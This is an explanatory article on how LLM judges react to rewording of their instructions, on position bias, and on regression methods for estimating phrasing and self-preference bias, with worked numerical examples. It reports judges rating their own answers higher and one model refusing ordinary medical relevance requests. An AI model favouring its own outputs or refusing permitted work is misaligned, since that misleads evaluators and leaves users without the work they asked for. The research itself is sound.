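An evaluator can also reword only the instruction. Most evaluators use one wording, so they never find out whether another would change the results. Yagubyan tried two wordings on ten questions, with two judges and 20 runs each. One wording began "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. However, the second wording also told the judge to work step by step, which changes the procedure as well as the phrasing. And when a judge is nearly undecided, the majority of 20 runs can change by chance.

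### Two wordings, two runs each

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran a much larger test with 25 judges and 880 items from existing human-labeled datasets. They wrote five wordings of the instruction for each of four tasks and tested every item with two of them. One wording for factuality is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another is "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

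Each judge received both versions twice, nearly always at temperature 0. The main measure is

loss = agreement between runs of the same wording − agreement between the two wordings,

where the first term is an average over both wordings. For a yes-or-no verdict, this equals the symmetric excess (p − q)² from the section on random changes, with p and q as the probabilities of "yes" under the two wordings.

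| Task | Items | The judge has to | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | 250 | say whether a statement is correct | 5.7 points |
| Preference | 130 | choose the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | 250 | choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Model size did not predict the loss. Among three Qwen3 judges, the loss on relevance was 3.2 points with 8 billion parameters, 0.4 with 14 billion and 3.6 with 32 billion.

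### Why ratings change more than choices

Rewording the instruction can change more verdicts when the judge gives a rating than when it chooses between two options, because a rating scale has more boundaries. Suppose a judge's underlying scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 5.5, it rounds them to a whole number from 1 to 5, and a new wording raises each score by 0.2. The rating changes if the underlying score was less than 0.2 below one of the four boundaries, which happens in 4 × 0.2 / 5 = 16% of cases. If the judge only chose between "high" and "low", there would be one boundary and 4% of the verdicts would change.

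Bellibatlu and colleagues checked this by counting ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The loss on coherence fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, so about 59% of it came from the width of the scale, though a different cut-off would have removed a different share. The remaining loss is still the largest of the four, about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

Most of the changed ratings moved by only one point, which matters little in an average over many summaries but more if an evaluator accepts every summary rated 4 or higher.

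By the same reasoning, the small losses on the other tasks may make a yes-or-no judge look more stable than it is. At temperature 0, a judge whose probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.6 still outputs "yes", so the test records no change.

Coherence was also the hardest task. The best judge matched the human rating on 45.2% of summaries, and a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 34.8%. Judges that can't tell a 3 from a 4 can easily change their rating when the wording changes.

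### Judges too noisy to measure

Llama-3.1-8B gave the same coherence rating under both wordings of the instruction for 66.8% of the summaries, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 62.8%. But when the wording stayed the same, Llama repeated every rating, while DeepSeek repeated only 63.0%. Rewording therefore reduced agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 for DeepSeek.

Wording may still affect DeepSeek substantially, because noise in a judge's verdicts makes the measured loss smaller. Suppose a new wording reverses the more likely verdict on 10% of the items. If the judge is certain each time, p goes from 1 to 0 on those items and the loss is 10 points. If p goes from 0.7 to 0.3, each of those items contributes only 0.4² = 0.16, and the loss is 1.6 points.

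Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a judge's result on a task when repeat agreement is below 90%. This excludes 11 of the 98 results, six of them on coherence. They chose the limit after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and hid the entire effect. The limit affects the averages because it selects judges by repeat agreement, which is also used to calculate the loss. Without it, the average loss would be 15.8 points instead of 18.1 on coherence, and 3.9 instead of 3.4 on relevance.

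The way an evaluator runs the judge can cause the same problem. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software, which sent fifty items at a time and offered no control over temperature, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. Its loss shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though its ratings had become less dependable. An evaluator should measure both numbers in the same set-up they will use for the real judging.

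### Judges from one vendor are not independent

The 25 judges come from only eight vendors, and seven of the judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor tend to share training data and methods. If that training makes the Qwen models sensitive to a certain phrase, a simple average across judges counts the same weakness seven times, as if the seven results were independent.

A small constructed example shows what this does to the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average. Four judges lose 8, 8, 2 and 2 points, the first two from one vendor and the last two from another. The average is 5, and the deviations from it are +3, +3, −3 and −3. If the judges were independent, the standard error would be

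√(36 / (4 × 3)) ≈ 1.7 points.

To cluster by vendor, the evaluator first adds up the deviations within each vendor, which gives +6 and −6. With N judges, G vendors and S for each vendor's sum,

standard error = √(G / (G − 1) × ΣS² / N²) = √(2 × 72 / 16) = 3 points.

That is the standard error of two observations, 8 and 2, which is about all the evidence these four judges provide.

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of agreement below 2 points as unimportant, a limit they set after seeing the first judge's results. When the judges were treated as independent, all four losses were significantly above that limit. Clustering made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and only the losses for coherence and factuality remained significantly above it. The published standard errors give 95% confidence intervals of about 11 to 25 points for coherence, 2.9 to 8.5 for factuality,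 1.6 to 7.4 for preference and 1.0 to 5.8 for relevance. Rewording probably reduces agreement on preference and relevance, but the loss could be too small to matter. If the limit had been 5 points, only the loss for coherence would have been significantly above it.

The earlier claim that the task matters more than the choice of judge also does not appear in the new study, which tests 25 judges. That claim was based on three Anthropic judges, which had similar losses because they were related. Among the 25 judges, the gap between the most and least sensitive judge on a single task ranges from 12 to 27 points, while a typical judge's losses differ by about 15 points between tasks. The new study still includes no OpenAI models.

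Even judges from different vendors may not err independently. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families shared so many errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

### What went wrong in the first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the earlier version after reviewers found faults in it. Its 75 items were hard-coded in the program, although the paper described them as coming from established benchmarks. The correct answer always came first in the pairwise tasks, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfectly accurate and stable.

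One factuality instruction also reversed the meaning of YES and NO. It asked whether a response contained errors, so a judge that considered the response accurate had to answer NO to this wording and YES to the others. The scoring counted that as a contradiction. The problem showed up as a flip rate that was almost the same for every judge. Models differ, so a rate that barely varies between them probably comes from the test.

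The rebuilt version had new faults, which the researchers found before they published it:

- The program alternated correct and incorrect statements and rotated the wordings in step with them, so the pair of wordings revealed the right answer.
- Some responses appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels, so even a consistent judge was bound to be wrong on one of them.
- To stop longer responses from winning too often, the researchers removed comparisons that a longer response had won. They removed them by the size of the human majority, which left one group with much closer calls than the other.

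They found these faults by measuring how often simple rules that ignore the meaning of the text would be right. In the final data, always choosing A is right 50% of the time, and choosing the longer text is right 48% of the time on relevance and 51% on preference. Choosing the passage that shares more words with the query is right 54% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Any evaluator can run such checks before sending requests to a judge.

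No independent person or model has confirmed that the two wordings in each pair ask for the same judgment. Most pairs seem to, but the "stronger" response is not always the "better" one, and some of the loss on preference could come from such differences in meaning.

### Rewording a safety policy

In safety evaluation, the instruction can be a whole policy. The judge reads the policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then calls the agent's behavior safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a policy in three ways that should not change any verdict:

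- They changed the syntax, for example from active to passive voice.
- They replaced words with equivalents, such as "must not" with "is prohibited from".
- They moved exceptions out of the individual rules into a section at the beginning.

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the obligations, the exceptions and the burden of proof. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found all six points unchanged.

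In a separate test, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". The middle three columns of the table give the excess flip rate, and the last column gives all flips.

| Judge | Repeat disagreement | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exceptions | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
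| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the disagreement between repeated runs, and Gemini was even more sensitive to changes in syntax. In one case, an agent had refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe after an irrelevant exception was moved to the beginning. The second verdict was more sensible, but moving the exception should not have affected the result.

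The second test is necessary because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the first one perfectly. Its verdicts wouldn't change with either the wording or the strictness of the policy. A judge that tossed a coin would also pass the first test, since half of its verdicts would flip with or without a rewrite. In the second test, its flips would go equally often in both directions. Of the real judges' 516 flips in that test, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

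Judges distinguish real changes to the instruction from meaningless ones, though not perfectly. In tests by Weng and colleagues, DeepSeek changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient and at most 9.1% beyond chance when only the wording changed. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength and can't tell them apart.

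The second test also doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed. In the main sample from ASSEBench, one of the study's two sources, human labels under a strict and a lenient standard differ for half of the items. If the 200 items in this test have the same mix, a judge that followed the labels would change about half of its verdicts. In that case, DeepSeek may have changed too many and Haiku too few. Comparing the changed verdicts with the labels item by item would show whether the right ones changed.

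### Flips on clear cases

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge in the study, showed no excess flips. Yet 31% of its flips followed an equivalent rewrite of the instruction on a clear case, where the strict and lenient human labels agree. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that even a frontier model's verdicts depend on how the instruction is worded.

But the 31% is a share of Sol's flips, not of its verdicts, and it includes flips that may have nothing to do with rewording. Sol changed its verdict about as often when the policy stayed the same, so chance could have produced all of these flips. Three of the experiment's five kinds of rewrite were equivalent to the original. If half of the items are clear and the flips are spread evenly, 0.5 × 3/5 = 30% of the flips will be on clear items with equivalent rewrites. Sol's figure therefore suggests that its random changes affect clear cases about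 as often as ambiguous ones. That is a weakness, since a good judge should change its verdict mainly on ambiguous cases, but it isn't evidence of phrasing bias.

This share also dominates the study's overall score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.54 for Sol and 0.70 for GPT-5.4-mini. A judge that flipped one verdict in a thousand would score 0 if that flip fell in this group, so the separate figures are more useful than the score.

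The results also depend on the policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess under the first policy and the highest under a second one with a different structure. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that was stable in a published table will be equally stable with another policy.

### Asking the opposite question

Another way to reword an instruction is to turn the question around. A judge that says "yes" when asked whether a text is harmful should say "no" when asked whether it is harmless. Here is a constructed example with 200 texts:

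| | "Is it harmless?" Yes | "Is it harmless?" No |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is it harmful?" Yes** | 18 (yes both times) | 80 (harmful both times) |
| **"Is it harmful?" No** | 96 (harmless both times) | 6 (no both times) |

The judge contradicts itself on 18 + 6 = 24 texts, or 12%. If it had no preference between "yes" and "no", these contradictions would split about evenly. The split of 18 to 6 gives p ≈ 0.02 in a paired sign test, so this judge tends to say "yes". If the upper left cell held 6 and the lower right held 18, it would tend to say "no".

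The number of texts this judge flags depends on how the evaluator words the question. It flags 98 when asked "Is it harmful?" but only 86 when asked "Is it harmless?", because it clears the other 114.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges such pairs of questions about 3,300 items. The judges had to decide whether answers were truthful, whether comments were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether responses gave real help with a prohibited goal. The study reports how often each judge contradicted itself and how far its share of "yes" replies was from one half. That distance is half the difference between the "yes both times" and "no both times" shares, so simple arithmetic recovers both:

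| Judge | Yes both times | No both times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9% | 31.5% |

The four OpenAI models in the study all leaned toward "no" and the four Llama models toward "yes", while the Qwen models went both ways. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no lean overall, yet it contradicted itself on 91.6% of the grammar items, which is why an evaluator should draw up a separate table for each task. Random answers would have been contradictory on only half of those items, so the model's answers seem to have depended little on whether the question was negated.

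GPT-5-mini's verdicts conflicted on 5.7% of items on average when the question was reworded, but on only 0.8% when the same question was repeated, so chance explains little of the inconsistency. Hwang and colleagues didn't measure how often the other 13 judges' verdicts changed when the same question was repeated.

Some contradictions may be defensible, because a mildly rude comment can be neither clearly toxic nor clearly non-toxic. Negative questions are also ambiguous in English. A "no" to "Is the answer not truthful?" can mean that the answer isn't truthful. But some of GPT-5's explanations contradict each other. GPT-5 wrote that a response about stealing from a charity did not give concrete guidance, because it was too vague, and also that it did not avoid giving concrete guidance, because it described a specific tactic.

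Some changes to the question alter more than its wording. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) changed "Is this statement correct?" to "Is this speaker correct?" and found that performance changed by 9.24% on average. The second version also placed the statement in a short dialogue, so the judge had to assess a person's claim in context, which is arguably a different task.

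### When the wording changes the ranking

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five wordings of each instruction with five judge models on twelve datasets. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a judge says "yes" 90% of the time, two sets of verdicts agree by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

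When the wording stayed the same, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in the paper's results table, although the text gives 0.24. Ten people who rated answers under those wordings reached 0.80. Judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer was supported by given evidence (0.69). They were least consistent when judging the quality of a dialogue response with a yes or no (0.26) and when rating open-ended responses from 1 to 10 (0.28). Fleiss' kappa counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, which may explain part of the low figure for the 1 to 10 ratings but can't explain the one for the yes-or-no judgments.

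The wordings were not perfectly equivalent either. People who compared them rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. One version has the judge decide whether a response is "understandable", and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. A dense but correct explanation could meet the first standard but not the second.

Subasic and colleagues also had a judge rank four models under each wording. When it assessed the correctness of short factual answers, 43.3% of the models' positions changed between wordings, and one model ranged from first place to last. The ranking never changed on one set of everyday dialogues. This is surprising because individual verdicts were more stable on factual tasks. One possible reason is that the four models answered the factual questions about equally well, so a few changed verdicts were enough to reorder them.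 Each ranking used only 100 items, and the study doesn't report how often rankings changed when the wording stayed the same, so some of the changes in ranking may be noise.

Combining the wordings brought the scores closer to human ratings. The table gives the correlation for the three datasets with public human scores:

| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
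| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The average is a fairer comparison than the last column, which looks best but leaves out every item on which no score got more than half of the five votes. Those are probably the hardest items. Averaging still takes five requests instead of one, and Subasic and colleagues didn't test whether five runs of a single wording would have helped as much.

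### Is it only a problem of reading the verdict?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score the replies. For example, if option B is Paris and the model writes "The answer is Paris", a rigid matching rule that expects the letter B marks the reply as wrong. If another wording leads the model to reply with just the letter, its accuracy appears to rise, even though it gave the right answer both times. Sensitivity fell considerably when a language model, rather than a matching rule, assessed the replies.

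Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this comparison is about models that answer questions. If a judge replaces the matching rule, someone still has to check whether the judge's verdicts depend on the wording. Their judges also had to return a single word, letter or digit, which leaves little room for misreading. Llama-3.1-8B returned a readable rating for every summary and still lost 33.2 points on coherence, so misreading can't explain that loss.

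Unreadable replies do explain some of the other drops. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to lose 15.8 points on relevance, but 32.7% of its replies were unreadable under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and the scoring counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement. Some of the relevance instructions omitted the requirement to reply with only a letter. Sonnet also refused to answer about a quarter of these requests, which concerned medical texts about COVID-19. The researchers had already set this result aside because Sonnet's repeat agreement was below 90%.

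Unreadable replies can matter even more in the policy test. For Gemini 3 Flash, Weng and colleagues report an excess flip rate of 7.6% across all three kinds of equivalent rewrite if they leave out unreadable verdicts, and 26.6% if they count each one as a flip. The lower figure describes how wording affects Gemini's readable verdicts, and the higher is a worst case for a system that needs a verdict every time. An evaluator should report both and count refusals separately, because a new wording can change whether the judge answers.

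## Estimating position, phrasing and quality together

The paired tests change one thing at a time, but often the verdicts already exist. An evaluator may have compared ten language models on hundreds of questions and swapped the answers in only some of the comparisons, with answers that differ in headings, length and confidence at once. A paired sign test would discard every comparison without a swapped partner, and it could not separate the effect of headings from that of length. A regression can use all the verdicts to estimate the effects of quality, position and wording together, although some of these effects can't be separated however many verdicts there are.

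### The Bradley-Terry model with an order effect

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each competitor a quality score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often one beats the other. Here the competitors are the language models under comparison, or candidates. If q is a candidate's quality,

log-odds that X beats Y = q(X) − q(Y).

A gap of 0 gives X a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it 73% and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

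To include position, the evaluator adds an order effect b, which measures the advantage of first place. It is negative if the judge favors second place:

log-odds that the first answer wins = q(first) − q(second) + b.

To include wording, the evaluator adds a term for each cue. Let x be 1 if an answer has headings and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the number of log-odds that headings are worth to the judge:

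log-odds that the first answer wins = q(first) − q(second) + b + c × [x(first) − x(second)].

If both answers have headings, the last term is zero. Other cues, such as length or an apology, each get a term of the same form.

The table shows how often X wins in each order when the order effect is 0.4 and no cue is present. The last column gives the expected number of flips in 100 pairs if the verdicts in the two orders are independent.

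| Quality gap in favor of X | X wins when first | X wins when second | Difference | Flips to first and to second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 40.1% | 19.7 points | 36 and 16 |
| 1 | 80.2% | 64.6% | 15.6 points | 28 and 13 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 83.2% | 8.5 points | 15 and 7 |
| 4 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 1.4 points | 3 and 1 |

The judge has the same bias in every row, but swapping the order moves the win rate by about 20 points when the answers are equal and by only 8.5 points when they have a gap of 2. The order effect is a better figure to use across data sets than the flip rate because it doesn't depend on how close the answers in a pair are, as long as the judge's bias is constant.

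### Which comparisons reveal the order effect

To fit the model, the evaluator turns each comparison into a row of numbers and runs a logistic regression. In this constructed example, X and Z use headings and Y doesn't:

| First | Second | X | Y | Z | Order | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | Z | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| X | Z | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The evaluator first fixes the overall level of quality, for example by making the scores add up to zero. The regression then estimates one number for each of the last five columns. It can separate two effects only if their columns contain different information.

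*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for separating the order effect from quality. The comparisons must connect all the candidates, directly or through other candidates, and contain at least one loop in which the orders don't cancel. A loop is a chain of comparisons that starts and ends at the same candidate. Each step counts as +1 if the candidate it leaves was shown first and −1 if that candidate was shown second. If the total isn't zero, the orders don't cancel and the loop reveals the order effect.

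The shortest such loop is a pair judged in both orders, with a total of 2. A loop of three comparisons also works, whatever the orders, because three terms that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. No pair in the table above was judged in both orders, but suppose headings have no effect and X beats Y 80.2% of the time, Y beats Z 71.1% of the time and X beats Z 87.0% of the time. The log-odds are 1.4, 0.9 and 1.9. Without an order effect, the first two would add up to the third. They add up to 2.3, so the order effect is 0.4.

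This indirect estimate assumes that quality gaps add up. If the judge preferred X to Y for one reason and Y to Z for another, they might not, and the regression would count the discrepancy as position bias. Swapped pairs don't depend on that assumption, so some are worth including even when the condition doesn't require them.

A common design fails the condition. Suppose an evaluator compares ten candidates with one reference model and always puts the reference second. The comparisons form no loops, so the evaluator could raise all ten quality scores by 0.4 and lower the order effect by 0.4 without changing any prediction. The ranking of the ten candidates would still be right, since they all had the same advantage, but nobody could tell whether a candidate that beat the reference was better or merely came first. Putting the reference first in some of the comparisons solves the problem.

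Cai and colleagues tested how few swaps are enough in practice. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM, then picked five judges that were sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the swapped order. A statistical model that did not include order or the identity of the judge predicted human preferences much worse on this unbalanced data than on balanced data. The performance of the model with an order effect for each judge hardly changed, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

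### Does the judge like headings, or are those answers better?

The last column of the design table, for headings, has a worse problem than the order column. In every row, its entry equals the sum of the entries for X and Z, so the column adds no information, and the regression can't distinguish a judge that favors headings from one that favors X and Z for their quality.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this always happens when every answer has its own quality score and a fixed cue. Take any amount away from the coefficient for the cue, add the same amount to the quality of every answer that has it, and all the predictions stay the same. Here are two invented sets of values, both with an order effect of 0.4:

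| | Set 1: the judge likes headings | Set 2: the judge ignores headings |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of X (headings) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Quality of Y (no headings) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Quality of Z (headings) | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Coefficient for headings | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| X beats Y when X is first | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Y beats Z when Y is first | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| X beats Z when X is first | 80.2% | 80.2% |

The predictions for the swapped orders also match. But Y is the best answer in the first set and X is the best in the second, and no further comparisons between these three answers could show which set is right.

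Xu and colleagues checked this on verdicts from real judges by measuring, in nats, how strongly the data favored one value of the coefficient over another. One nat means that the verdicts are about 2.7 times as probable under one value as under the other. The evidence was 0.0000 nats in 48 sets of answers, including the largest sets, which contained 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Software will often still return a coefficient, because many programs add a penalty that pulls estimates toward zero and so selects one of the equally good solutions. In the model that Xu and colleagues examine, the penalty assigns to bias whatever part of the apparent quality correlates with the cue. That is correct only if the cue is unrelated to real quality.

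They tried the correction in both situations. In the first, they built sets of 30 factual answers in which wordiness was unrelated to accuracy, and had judges find the five best. The correction raised the share of these that Llama-3.1-8B found from 50% to 82%. In the second, they used the news summaries in SummEval, where people also tended to rate longer summaries higher. Correcting for length lowered the share from 52% to 43%, because it removed real differences in quality along with the bias.

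### What breaks the tie

A matched rewrite supplies the missing information. The judge compares answer X with X′, the same answer without its headings, in both orders. If headings affect the judge as much as in the first set of values, X wins 68.4% of these comparisons on average. If headings have no effect, X wins 50% on average.

The regression has to give both versions the same quality score. If it scores them separately, it can explain a 68.4% win rate by treating X′ as a worse answer, and it again cannot distinguish phrasing bias from a difference in quality. The estimate relies on the evaluator's knowledge that the content is the same, so a careless rewrite would undermine all of it. Xu and colleagues analyzed the same verdicts both ways. With shared quality scores, the evidence about the coefficient rose from 10.8 nats with 8 pairs of versions to 172.7 nats with 40, while with separate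 scores it remained zero.

External quality labels can also separate the effect of phrasing from that of quality. Xu and colleagues used the labels in LLMBar to fit a correction for length and formatting. The correction raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels from 58% to 86% on one set of misleading pairs and lowered it from 94% to 93% on the ordinary pairs.

A few labels can at least show whether to use a correction. Xu and colleagues propose switching it on only if the corrected verdicts agree with a small labeled sample at least as well as the originals do. With ten or more labels, this rule never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. The rule is also conservative. Even with 40 labels, it switched on the correction in only 59% of the cases where the cue was misleading.

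Adding judges helps only partly. If all judges use the same quality scores, the comparisons can show how much more one judge likes headings than another, but not how much either judge should like them. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two model families, each with one candidate and one judge. If both judges split their verdicts evenly, the candidates may be equally good and the judges fair, or the first candidate may be better, with the first judge biased against its own family and the second biased toward its own. A judge from a third family would distinguish the two cases, provided it has no preference between the first two families.

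The proof by Xu and colleagues covers cues that stay fixed for each item. If each candidate has a single quality score and writes both long and short answers, the regression can estimate a coefficient for length, possibly very precisely. But a candidate may write longer answers to questions it can answer more fully. The coefficient then combines the judge's preference for length with the real merit of the longer answers, and a narrow confidence interval does not rule this out.

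### Random effects for judges and questions

An order effect can differ between judges and between questions. A mixed model allows for this by splitting it into parts:

order effect for judge k on question i = b + u(k) + v(i).

Here b is the average, u(k) is judge k's departure from it, and v(i) is question i's. The departures are random effects, which means the evaluator assumes they follow a bell curve around zero and has the software estimate its width. Quality gaps can also have a random effect for each question, since a candidate may be better at maths than at poetry.

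The width tells the software how far to trust a noisy estimate for a single judge. In a constructed example, the average order effect is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.9 between judges. One judge's own data give an estimate of 1.4, with a standard error of 0.6. The mixed model gives those data a weight of

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.69,

which leads to an estimate of 0.2 + 0.69 × (1.4 − 0.2) ≈ 1.03. With more comparisons, the standard error would shrink and the estimate would move closer to 1.4.

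The average alone can be misleading, because opposite biases cancel. Xu and colleagues report an order effect for each of their 15 judges. The effects average only 0.24, so a pooled regression might suggest that these judges choose the first of two equal answers about 56% of the time. But the average size of the effects, ignoring the sign, is 0.89. DeepSeek-chat's effect was −2.40, which means it chooses the second answer 92% of the time, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's was +1.74, which means it chooses the first 85% of the time. An evaluator who fits a mixed model should therefore report the standard deviation between judges along with the average.

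Three or four judges are too few to estimate that standard deviation well, so it is safer to estimate a separate order effect for each judge, as Cai and colleagues and Liu and colleagues do. The tests in *DIAL* can then check whether one judge's effect is zero and whether two judges have the same effect.

Biases on different questions can also cancel out, as they apparently did for the judge Perplexity Decider. A random effect for questions can reveal this if the evaluator has several verdicts on each question in both orders.

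Even an evaluator who isn't interested in individual prompts has to account for them when calculating uncertainty. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, five judges compared eight candidates, and verdicts on the same prompt tended to agree. Treating the verdicts as independent produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true win probability only 83% to 84% of the time. Grouping the verdicts by prompt raised this to between 94% and 95%.

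Grouping by prompt doesn't help if the regression leaves out the bias. When Liu and colleagues omitted position, length and family from the regression but still grouped by prompt, the intervals contained the true value 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and 36% with 10,000. The larger sample made the intervals narrower but left them centered on the wrong value.

### Regression against human scores

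If a judge scores one answer at a time, human scores of the same answers can stand in for quality. A simple version of the regression is

judge's score = strictness + slope × human score + bias × cue + error.

The strictness term accounts for a judge that scores everything higher or lower than people do, and the slope accounts for one that uses a wider or narrower range of scores. The bias is the remaining difference in the judge's scores between answers with the cue and answers without it, when people gave both the same score.

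*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether judges favor their own answers. The cue was authorship, with one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers by other models from its family. Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the bias is 0.25. If people gave two answers 0.5 each, the judge would give its own answer 0.25 more than the other, for example 0.65 instead of 0.40. The human scores are needed because a judge that gives its own answers the highest marks may have written the best answers.

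Nine models answered 596 prompts, then three people and the same nine models scored the answers on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores would predict, while Llama 3 8B scored its own lower. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between candidates, whose average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1. The 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the bias.

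The same regression can measure phrasing bias if the cue is headings or a confident tone. It works only as well as the human scores do. Suppose headings add 0.5 points to the judge's score, and the judge otherwise agrees with people exactly. The regression then finds the following:

| Points that people add for headings | Bias that the regression finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.3 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
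| 0.7 | −0.2 |

The regression measures how much more the judge favors a cue, such as headings, than people do. If people favor headings as much as the judge does, the estimated bias is zero. If people favor them more, the judge appears to penalize them. This measure may be enough for predicting human preferences, but it is not enough for assessing accuracy.

Leaving one bias out of the regression can also distort the estimate of another. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that if a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones itself, its length bias can hide a bias toward its own answers. Adding length to their regression barely changed their estimates.

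Random errors in the human scores flatten the slope, so the regression corrects for only part of the real difference in quality and counts the rest as bias. For example, if answers with headings are truly one point better, and half of the variation in human scores among otherwise similar answers is noise, the slope drops from 1 to 0.5 and an unbiased judge appears to favor headings by half a point. This is a realistic concern in *Play Favorites*, where raters agreed little beyond chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28), although averaging three ratings removes some of the noise.

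Software can sometimes provide a better reference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges check requirements that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to accept a failing answer of its own as one from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests overall, so this ratio probably compares two small error rates, but the judge's preferences can't have affected the reference.

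For medical answers, where no program could check most of the criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. They warn that this underestimates the bias, because every model family in the study had a vote.

### Combining many verdicts with a few human ones

A judge with no position bias can still disagree with people, so *DIAL* has a second stage that uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' ranking. With 20 candidates, ranking from human votes alone requires estimating 19 free quality scores. If the judges already have the relative gaps between the scores right, the human votes are needed only to estimate one number, the overall scale. The expected error from sampling is then about one nineteenth as large.

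If the judges get the gaps wrong, collecting more human votes doesn't help, because the method can only stretch or compress the wrong ranking. Cai and colleagues therefore also let the human votes change the ranking itself. They choose how much weight to give the judges' verdicts by checking how well the result predicts human votes left out of the fit. On Chatbot Arena, human votes alone didn't give usable scores in every trial until there were at least 800 comparisons, because a candidate that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. The combined method agreed well with the human ranking even with fewer comparisons.

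### Correcting a ranking or averaging both orders

The simplest way to correct for position bias is to average the verdicts from both orders, but this pulls win probabilities toward 50%. Averaging log-odds avoids the problem, but it can't be done directly when the judge returns only a letter for its preferred answer. In that case, a Bradley-Terry model with an order effect can make the same correction by estimating the log-odds from many comparisons.

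This may not matter for a single judge, because averaging does not change the candidates' ranking if the model of Cai and colleagues is right.

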